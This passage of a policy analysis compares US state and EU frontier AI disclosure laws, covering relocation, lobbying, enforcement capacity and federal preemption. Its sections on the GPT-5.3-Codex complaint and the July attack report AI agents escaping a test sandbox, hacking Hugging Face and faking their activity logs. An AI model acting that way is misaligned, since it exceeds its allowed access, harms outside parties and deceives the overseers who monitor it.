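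The Future of Life Institute thinks the Act could still cover a developer that sells a model only outside Europe, if the buyer builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. Nobody has yet confirmed that reading in practice.

A developer might also try to avoid disclosure duties by splitting itself into subsidiaries. All three states add affiliates' revenue together, so dividing sales among subsidiaries would not bring a developer under the $500 million threshold. But it might train a model in one subsidiary and offer it to the public through another. SB 53 requires a transparency report only on release to a "third party", and the subsidiary that trained the model could argue that it owes no report because its sister company is not a third party. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, but legislators could remove the doubt by treating affiliates as a single developer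 for every duty.

### A move from California to Texas

Suppose that in 2028 a large developer moves its headquarters, staff and training from California to Texas, which has no frontier disclosure law. The developer still serves users in all fifty states and in Europe.

| Duty | After the move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California framework and transparency report | Survive | The company still trains frontier models and offers them to Californians |
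| California incident reports and internal-use filings | Survive on the wording | SB 53 has no location test, but a legal challenge is likelier if everything happened in Texas |
| New York framework, transparency report and incident reports | Survive for models offered in New York | The company deploys them there |
| New York internal-use filing | Probably lapses for a model kept in Texas | The model is outside the scope clause |
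| Illinois registration and audit | Survive | The company still deploys models in Illinois |
| EU Model Report and incident reports | Survive for models on the EU market | The location of the company is irrelevant |
| California whistleblower protection | Uncertain for staff in Texas | State employment law mainly protects people who work in the state |

Whistleblowers may lose the most. SB 53 lets an employee who suffers retaliation seek an injunction in a county where the employer does business. A Texas company with Californian customers would still do business in California, which helps an employee find a court but does not settle whether California's Labor Code protects somebody who has only ever worked in Austin. California's attorney general would also find it harder to investigate, because most of the witnesses and records would be in another state.

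The developer could escape the other duties only by giving up its customers in three large states and Europe. Breaking the law would cost less, since California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. A developer that wants to disclose less would therefore do better to stay and write a vague framework than to leave, so the threat of relocation is a poor reason to weaken these laws.

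American companies can incorporate in any state, and that state's law then governs relations between their directors and shareholders. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have chosen Delaware, which earns a large share of its budget from corporate fees. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary called this a race to the bottom that favoured managers. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a badly governed company, which gives managers a reason to pick good law.

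Robert Daines found in 2001 that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage had disappeared by the late 1990s. Even if Winter was right about Delaware, his argument applies poorly to AI, because the people a model might harm do not set a price on the developer's choice of law. None of the four AI regimes depends on where a company is incorporated.

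### Ireland and the one-stop-shop

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Under its "one-stop-shop", a company that operates in several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. That country is Ireland for Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*.

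Several of these companies came to Ireland for its low corporate tax long before 2018, so their presence there is weak evidence that they were looking for a lenient privacy regulator. Ireland better illustrates what happens when one national office receives most of the biggest cases.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission started slowly. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* cites research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, which found that 98 percent of the 164 major cross-border cases the commission led were unresolved in May 2021. In three years the commission had sent other European regulators four draft decisions. Spain had produced ten times as many on a smaller budget, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland is 'worst bottleneck' for enforcing EU data privacy law*. However, a count of drafts gives a small complaint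 the same weight as an inquiry into Facebook.

ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) reports that Ireland had finished only eight big investigations by May 2023. The European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, had overruled 67 percent of Ireland's decisions in investigative EU cases and demanded tougher penalties. Some press reports give 75 percent, which was ICCL's figure before it issued a correction. Agence Europe reports that 83 percent of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in "amicable resolution", a settlement without a formal decision.

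Ireland's defenders point to its fines, which have reached €4.04 billion since 2018, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2025 Ireland imposed nearly €531 million of the roughly €1.1 billion in data protection fines across Europe, according to figures in Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it concluded 208 cross-border complaints that year, 43 percent more than in 2024. The commission now has 295 staff, according to Mondaq's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*.

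These totals make the office look somewhat stricter than it is. A single decision against TikTok accounts for €530 million of the 2025 figure. Ireland imposed the largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, after the Board ordered a penalty that Ireland had not proposed. The €4 billion therefore partly reflects the other regulators' power to overrule Ireland. Companies also contest the results, and the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes a rise in lawsuits over its cross-border inquiries.

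The EU has adopted a reform that heise online's *GDPR* describes as primarily about the "Ireland problem". It harmonises procedures between countries and, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*, gives regulators a shared electronic file in which they can follow a case before the lead regulator drafts its decision. The new rules apply from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025), almost nine years after the GDPR took effect. Companies will still have a lead regulator in their home country.

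The AI Act departs from this design for general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office as having "sole authority" to enforce the rules for these models. The European Commission's *Recital 162* justifies this as making the best use of central expertise, but it also means that a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving its European base from Dublin to Luxembourg.

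By centralising, Europe has replaced the risk of a slow national regulator with the risk of a slow central one, because no board of other regulators can overrule the AI Office if it fails to act. National authorities can ask it to act, companies that build on a model can complain to it, and a scientific panel can send it an alert, which it must respond to within two weeks, but none of them can fine a developer themselves.

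A developer cannot choose between the three American states either, because each enforces its own law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have allowed something closer to a choice. It would have shielded developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Developers could also have qualified by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had suggested a similar choice to California's governor in August 2025.

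The laws that passed are much stricter about letting developers follow federal rules instead of state ones. California must withdraw its approval of a federal reporting rule that stops being strict enough, and a developer that opts for an approved federal rule and then breaks it also breaks California law.

### Banks that chose a federal charter

An American bank can take its charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. By the early 2000s many states had passed laws against predatory mortgages, meaning loans with abusive terms. In January 2004 the OCC declared that most of these laws did not apply to banks with federal charters. The agency is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, so it gained revenue when a bank switched to a federal charter. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved their main American banks to federal charters that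 year, though they may have had other reasons too.

The OCC's decision changed the rules for national banks only in states that had such laws, so economists have used it as a natural experiment. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar, compares national banks in those states with national banks elsewhere. The newly exempt banks made more loans with prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a mortgage early. Where national banks had a large market share, their competitors, which had not been exempted, also made riskier loans that postponed repayment of the sum borrowed.

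In a separate 2017 paper, Di Maggio and Kermani compared counties where national banks were strong with counties where they were weak. They estimated that the exemption raised annual lending by about 11 percent during the boom, and a sharp fall followed. Lei Ding and colleagues found in 2012 that some types of loan from exempt lenders became more likely to default. The exemption was far from the only cause of the mortgage crisis, since many of the worst loans came from companies without a national charter. In 2010 Congress narrowed the exemption, ended it for national banks' subsidiaries and restricted switching by banks already in trouble with their regulator.

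This is the strongest precedent for worrying about a lenient federal option, because firms chose that option and their competitors then took more risks. The effect on competitors would probably be weaker for AI disclosure, because few customers will choose a model for its developer's vaguer framework, whereas a borrower may choose a lender for its low initial payments.

### Choosing the court

The state AI laws give developers little room to pick their jurisdiction. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties in each of the three states, so private plaintiffs cannot look for a sympathetic judge. A company trying to block a state's law would normally have to sue in a federal court in that state, because the officials it is suing are there.

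Federal agency rules can give challengers more choice of court. Opponents of the SEC's 2024 climate rule filed challenges in several appeals courts, and the Fifth Circuit briefly paused the rule before a random draw sent the cases to the Eighth Circuit. Congress can prevent this by naming a single court to hear challenges, as the Clean Air Act does for rules that apply nationwide. If Congress moved AI disclosure to a federal agency without naming a single court, developers could have more courts to choose from than they have now.

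### Lobbying over who writes the rules

Developers and their investors have tried hardest to influence which level of government sets disclosure duties. They have given the largest sums to political committees, which support or oppose candidates.

| Main funders | Committee | Aim | Money announced by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | A single national framework in place of separate state rules | $125 million raised in 2025 |
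| Meta | American Technology Excellence Project and related groups | State candidates who favour the AI industry | $65 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | Stronger safeguards; no preemption without them | $20 million |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In late 2025 an allied group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national framework. The amounts in the table are money raised or promised, only part of which the committees had spent by then. Direct lobbying of the federal government costs much less. Meta reported spending about $26 million on it in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic roughly $3 million each, across all the subjects they lobbied on.

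Supporters of regulation also choose their level of government. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. They had a much better chance of passing a bill in Sacramento than in a divided Congress.

Governor Pritzker of Illinois attributes federal inaction to industry money, calling many in Washington "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Springfield Business Journal reported.

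A company may still want one rule for reasons other than leniency. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an "emerging patchwork". A developer can reasonably fear what a tenth state might require even if the first three are manageable. It may also want competitors to follow the same rules, or prefer one expert regulator to several inexperienced ones. Anthropic has said that it prefers a federal standard to a patchwork, yet it endorsed SB 53 and funds a group that opposes weak preemption.

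The cost argument is weak until the audits begin, because Latham & Watkins expect companies to need only "modest adjustments" to their existing compliance programmes before then to meet Illinois's requirements.

A company's support for preemption doesn't show whether it wants uniformity or leniency, because either motive would lead it to welcome a weak national rule. Companies with different motives should react differently to a strict one. The draft Great American AI Act was a partial test, because it paired duties like California's with an override of state laws. Industry groups opposed it, but so did civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A national rule that included the Illinois audit would be a clearer test, because a developer that wanted only uniformity would have little reason to oppose it.

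## Who has the expertise and staff to enforce disclosure?

To enforce a disclosure duty, officials have to receive reports and keep them secret, judge whether published documents are good enough, investigate when something looks wrong, write detailed rules, and penalise companies that break them. No American government yet has the staff and powers for all five tasks. California has done the most, and its first year suggests that finding out what happened inside a company is much harder than reading what it publishes.

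| Job | California | New York | Illinois | Federal government | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No body receives them by law | AI Office |
| Judge whether a document is adequate | No express power | The same office, if it writes rules on the subject | Private auditors, who check compliance with the Act | No express power | AI Office |
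| Investigate | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Federal Trade Commission, under general consumer law | AI Office |
| Make rules | Office of Emergency Services, to approve an equivalent federal reporting rule | The same office | No express power | None for these duties | European Commission |
| Penalise | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts | None for these duties | European Commission, which can fine directly |

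### What California has to work with

Neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the attorney general has a clear power to tell a developer that its framework is too vague. Bullock thinks SB 53's light touch is mostly good, but sees no realistic way for the state to make xAI write a framework as detailed as its competitors'.

The Office of Emergency Services is large, but very little of its work involves AI. The governor's budget gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions for 2026–27, according to a California Senate budget paper. Almost three-quarters of that money is federal, and the office's nine divisions include earthquake safety and emergency communications. Its most relevant work is probably in homeland security, where it oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for information on cyber threats. A new AI Cyber Defense Program will run alongside the center's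 existing duties, according to the Escalon Times article *AI Cyber Defense Program now under consideration*. An office with this background should be able to keep a report secret and pass on an urgent warning, but working out why a model misbehaved requires staff with different expertise.

California has begun to recruit AI experts in very small numbers. In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, the California Council on Science and Technology placed its first two AI science advisers with the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology (Friedrich, 2026, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*).

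*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. Officials must also decide how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports to look at first. In a small example of the competition for staff, the guide's contributor notes show that one contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

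Reading the disclosures shouldn't require many people. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight large developers each publish one framework and six transparency reports a year, and file four internal-use summaries. That makes 8 × 11 = 88 documents. If two analysts spent a week on each, the work would take 176 person-weeks a year, or about four full-time staff.

An investigation takes a lot of staff and expertise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began building an AI accountability program in February 2026. His November suit against OpenAI lists eight other state lawyers, who complain that the company has withheld much of what they asked for.

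### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived its overseers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

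OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model.

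To decide who was right, the attorney general would have to settle two different questions, one of which is what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. State lawyers routinely handle disputes over what a document means.

The other question is whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for autonomous work. To decide who was right, the state would need staff who could repeat the tests, or at least explain what was wrong with them.

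Legislators had also made this kind of case harder to win. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false or misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company with an ambiguous framework may therefore have a defence against a charge of misleading the public, but the exemption would not excuse it for failing to follow the framework.

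Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the complaint seems to have led to no public action under SB 53. Uncertainty is understandable in a first case, but a developer that compares the law's penalties with this result might reasonably conclude that vague drafting carries little risk.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim should be easier to resolve, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Outsiders can do much of the work of enforcing a duty to publish without any special access, but almost none of it when the report is confidential.

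### The attack that California did not need to hear about

In July 2026, AI agents running on several OpenAI models escaped an environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and on 16 July described it publicly. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

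Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office that receives California's incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for the state's reporting duty, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. But OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

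The state's reading is persuasive on injury but less so on deception. A model's deception can be reportable without any injury, except in a test designed to provoke it. KQED treats OpenAI's test as falling under that exception. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of an independent review. A prosecutor could argue that the exception does not apply to deception the test was not designed to provoke. The state would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The AI Office may well have had a stronger claim to a report under the EU Code, which does not require an injury.

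Even a broader definition would depend on the developer noticing the incident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A 15-day or 72-hour deadline does not help much while the company is unaware of the incident.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Secrecy makes it hard for legislators to find out, and the anonymised yearly summaries will not help much.

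The outside review of the attack also shows why investigators need the power to demand evidence. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have asked about the earlier activity. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report was still far more informative than anything SB 53 required OpenAI to publish about the attack.

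State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the stricter bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly audits. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

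Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November.

The case rests on laws much older than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. Public nuisance law lets a government stop conduct that endangers the community, and has traditionally covered problems like pollution and blocked roads. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "unlawful" because it violates another statute, so SB 53 could still enter the case through that law.

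Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, told the public that it tested them under strict control, and did not follow its internal policies. The state also says that OpenAI's agents have attacked other targets, including foreign government databases containing health information.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Officials had decided that the reporting duty did not cover the July attack, so OpenAI presumably had no duty to report most of the other incidents either. Officials learned the number because an attorney general was already investigating.

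Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation. The state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In response to subpoenas, OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing some incidents in general terms, as Johnson (2026) also reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

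OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reply has some force, because OpenAI has disclosed more about these incidents than SB 53 required, and a company that expects a lawsuit after publishing such a report may publish less next time. But in his statement, Pusateri did not say whether the company gave the state a full list.

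The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. The unfair competition law caps fines at $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum fine for one. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company much more than either fine.

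Any state with similar consumer and nuisance laws could try a suit like this without a frontier AI statute, so SB 53 may matter less to California's enforcement than it seems. However, a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to learn how many incidents there were. With a broader reporting duty, the state could have known about them as they happened.

### New York and Illinois

New York chose a regulator with more relevant experience. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and since 2017 it has required them to report many cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act ordinarily sets. So its staff already know how to take in a confidential report quickly and ask a company for more information.

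The new AI office in New York's financial regulator will also have broader rule-making power than its Californian counterpart. It could try to specify what an adequate framework contains, while the rule-making clause in Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53 covers only the approval of federal reporting standards. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. Nobody can test that prediction until New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The act funds the office by charging large developers for its costs.

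Illinois has taken on the most demanding task with the least power to manage it. Its law requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not expressly authorize any agency to define these for frontier AI. Bullock expects a race to the bottom, because developers choose and pay their auditors and will prefer the ones who cause the least trouble. The Act bans fees that depend on an audit's findings, but this only partly prevents the problem, since a dissatisfied developer can hire another auditor the following year.

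Publishing audit summaries may slow such a race, because journalists and rival auditors can see if one auditor's summaries are always short and favourable. They will have trouble judging whether the auditor was lazy or the company was unusually careful without seeing the evidence. Illinois would probably need a small technical office to make that judgment, and four or five capable people might be enough to review a handful of audits a year.

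### CAISI and the AI Office

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has technical experience that the states lack, but almost none of their legal power. It tests frontier models with developers' cooperation and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not regulate. CAISI cannot demand a developer's framework, investigate an incident against a company's wishes, or fine anyone.

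The European Union has put both kinds of work in one place. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office supervises them. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Because the office already receives signatories' full frameworks and Model Reports, it should start an investigation with much more information than Bonta had in September.

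The EU's AI Office has a small staff for its range of duties. The Commission said in 2025 that the whole office had more than 125 people, many of whom work on research, industrial policy or other parts of the AI Act. Ireland's data protection regulator has more than twice as many staff. The comparison is rough, because the AI Office has far fewer companies to supervise under these rules.

The Commission's power to fine is only four months old, too new for a fair test. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. Many of Europe's privacy cases took years, so a fine in 2026 would have been remarkably quick by comparison. The first real evidence that the office is willing to act may be a demand for documents, which the public might never hear about.

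### The case for building capacity in Washington

Bullock's argument for federal enforcement is based on future risks, so it would hold even if the state offices were coping well today. AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, governments may need to intervene much more heavily than they do under any disclosure law. Bullock thinks only the federal government has the resources and constitutional position to run complex, high-stakes national security projects. Expertise takes more than a few months to build, so Congress should start building it now.

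The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and move it out of the standards institute. CAISI would license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and make rules about conflicts of interest. It could take away the licence of an auditor that approved everything, which would directly address the weakness Bullock identifies in Illinois.

A $100 million budget for CAISI would be useful but modest. A decade ago, California's Air Resources Board had more than four times as much for its vehicle programme, including subsidies. Even after authorising the money, Congress would have to appropriate it each year, and a later Congress could provide much less.

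Under the draft, CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing access to records, but Bullock notes that the developer might not have to act on the auditor's findings. Staff and money would not solve that problem unless Congress also gave the agency power to order improvements.

The history of drug regulation supports Bullock's point about building capacity early. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence, and she kept refusing until doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. She could do so because the agency already had scientific reviewers and the legal right to delay approval while it waited for evidence. A disclosure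 regulator with expert staff but no such right could document its concerns about a product but could not hold it back until they were answered.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the nuclear power industry, and by the 1970s critics thought the promotion was weakening the regulation. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants. CAISI faces a similar conflict because it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Moving CAISI out of the standards institute would not remove the conflict if Commerce stayed in charge of it.

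Nuclear regulation is also less centralised than Bullock's argument might suggest. Since 1959, federal law has let states take over regulating many radioactive materials, such as those in hospitals and factories, once federal officials find a state's programme adequate. Most states have done so. Reactors stay under federal safety rules because regulating them takes more expertise than most states could afford.

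A similar approach to AI would favour federal rules for auditors and federal analysis of complicated incidents. The case for moving the publication duty to the federal government would be much weaker, because a few state employees and some attentive outsiders can monitor it.

### Capacity is little use to an unwilling agency

The main objection to Bullock's argument is that an agency can have every expert it needs and still decide not to act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, and as of July 2026 Bullock had seen no public change in that position. Bullock takes the objection seriously but argues that Congress should create the legal powers anyway, so that officials can use them when political pressure grows. This is reasonable if state laws remain in force in the meantime, but much less so if they are displaced as soon as the federal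 law takes effect.

State attorneys general have been more willing to sue. Boone reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI before California's November case, over claims that its chatbots harmed children and gave dangerous advice. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they put speed and profit ahead of users' safety. Attorneys general from both parties have sued OpenAI, including Florida's, a Republican, and California's, a Democrat. Members of Congress demanded records from the company after the July attack but, according to Mission Local, had little success.

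In the best-known precedent, tobacco, state prosecutors with no special expertise in nicotine obtained one of the largest corporate disclosures in American history. Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in 1994, and other states followed. The 1998 settlements forced the companies to pay huge sums and release millions of pages of internal documents to the public. The FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it lacked the authority, and Congress did not grant that authority until 2009.

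Those cases came only after decades of illness, however, and the state suits against OpenAI also followed alleged harm. Most attorneys general are elected, which gives them a reason to act when the federal government doesn't, but also a reason to prefer cases with a famous defendant and a sympathetic victim. A dull inconsistency in a lesser-known developer's framework could be a better warning of catastrophe and still attract no prosecutor. Some of the suits against OpenAI concern advice given to individual users, which the frontier disclosure laws mostly don't cover.

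Federal inaction may not last either. Duball described press reports in the autumn that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The National Security Agency is to lead a voluntary programme that tests models' hacking abilities, so some federal officials will understand incidents like July's better than any official in Sacramento.

State prosecutors and federal technical agencies are therefore likely to fail for different reasons. A prosecutor may not understand the evidence, while a federal agency may understand it but decline to use it. This makes them better backups for each other than the three state reporting offices are for one another, especially if they can share information. Currently, Bonta has subpoena power and eight lawyers, CAISI has staff who test frontier models, and no disclosure law requires either to help the other.

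## Who has the legal power to impose or block these duties?

State disclosure laws bind developers because legislatures passed them and nobody with the power to set them aside has done so. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to federal law, meaning the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can tell them to look for grounds to challenge a state law, but the law stays in force until Congress overrides it, a court blocks it or the state repeals it.

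President Trump signed an order of this kind on 11 December 2025. SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. Schmidt (2026), in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, advised companies to keep complying with state rules in the meantime. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite the president's warning. Illinois enacted its audit law in July.

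### What the December 2025 order has produced

The order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and assigns tasks to four federal bodies, of which only the Justice Department finished on time.

| Part of the order | What it required | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | A Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws, within 30 days | Created on 9 January; apparently no suit against a frontier disclosure law |
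| Review of state laws | A Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws by 11 March | Missing in late April, with no sign of it since |
| Funding conditions | Rules by 11 March denying some broadband money to states on the list | States still waiting for full guidance at the end of September |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | A proceeding on a national AI disclosure standard, within 90 days of the list | Promised by the chair; apparently not opened |
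| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement by 11 March on when consumer law overrides state AI laws | Proposed in July |

The Justice Department memo that created the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lets it argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The preemption argument is little use against frontier disclosure laws because no federal regulation covers the same subject. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force changes nobody's obligations, since the department must still sue and win an injunction. It also says Commerce must first refer a law to the task force, but the order's wording lets the task force choose its own targets. Weak legal arguments may therefore explain better than the lack of a list from Commerce why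 the task force has left SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 alone.

The one known federal challenge concerned a different kind of law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a college place. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the law before its 30 June start date, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies guard against unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

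The Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department did not immediately say whether the case was part of the task force's work (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado then replaced the law, and the original rules were gone by mid-July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The lawsuit may have added pressure, but people were already trying to amend and delay the Act when xAI sued. The department's objection did not focus on the Act's disclosure and reporting duties. Its equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not regulate how a model treats different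 groups.

The Commerce list is a greater threat to disclosure laws because it must include state laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers "to disclose or report information". Two other parts of the order depend on the list, which Commerce had not published by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

One is money, because states on the list would lose access to what is left of a federal broadband programme after the networks have been paid for. That comes to $21 billion, or $420 million a state if fifty states shared it equally. The agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, postponed its guidance on this money in March (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September it said further guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not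 Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026), and senators were still pressing it at the end of that month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but the Supreme Court requires them to be clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive. An agency can add only the conditions Congress has authorised. A developer's safety framework seems to have little to do with rural broadband. The order seems to address this problem by directing the agency to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. It also directs other agencies to consider whether they could make states promise not to enforce their AI laws while receiving certain grants. Such a promise would leave SB 53 in law but unenforced, without the need for a court ruling.

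The FCC's task is the closest to disclosure. It must consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Its chair, Brendan Carr, has said that the agency will open a proceeding and is "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. But the FCC can override state law only within the powers Congress gave it, which concern communications networks. The attorneys general of 23 jurisdictions raised this objection in an earlier FCC inquiry, arguing in a filing published by the California Attorney General that preempting state AI laws is far beyond the agency's authority. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* lists laws they were defending, such as those on rents set by AI and new consumer scams.

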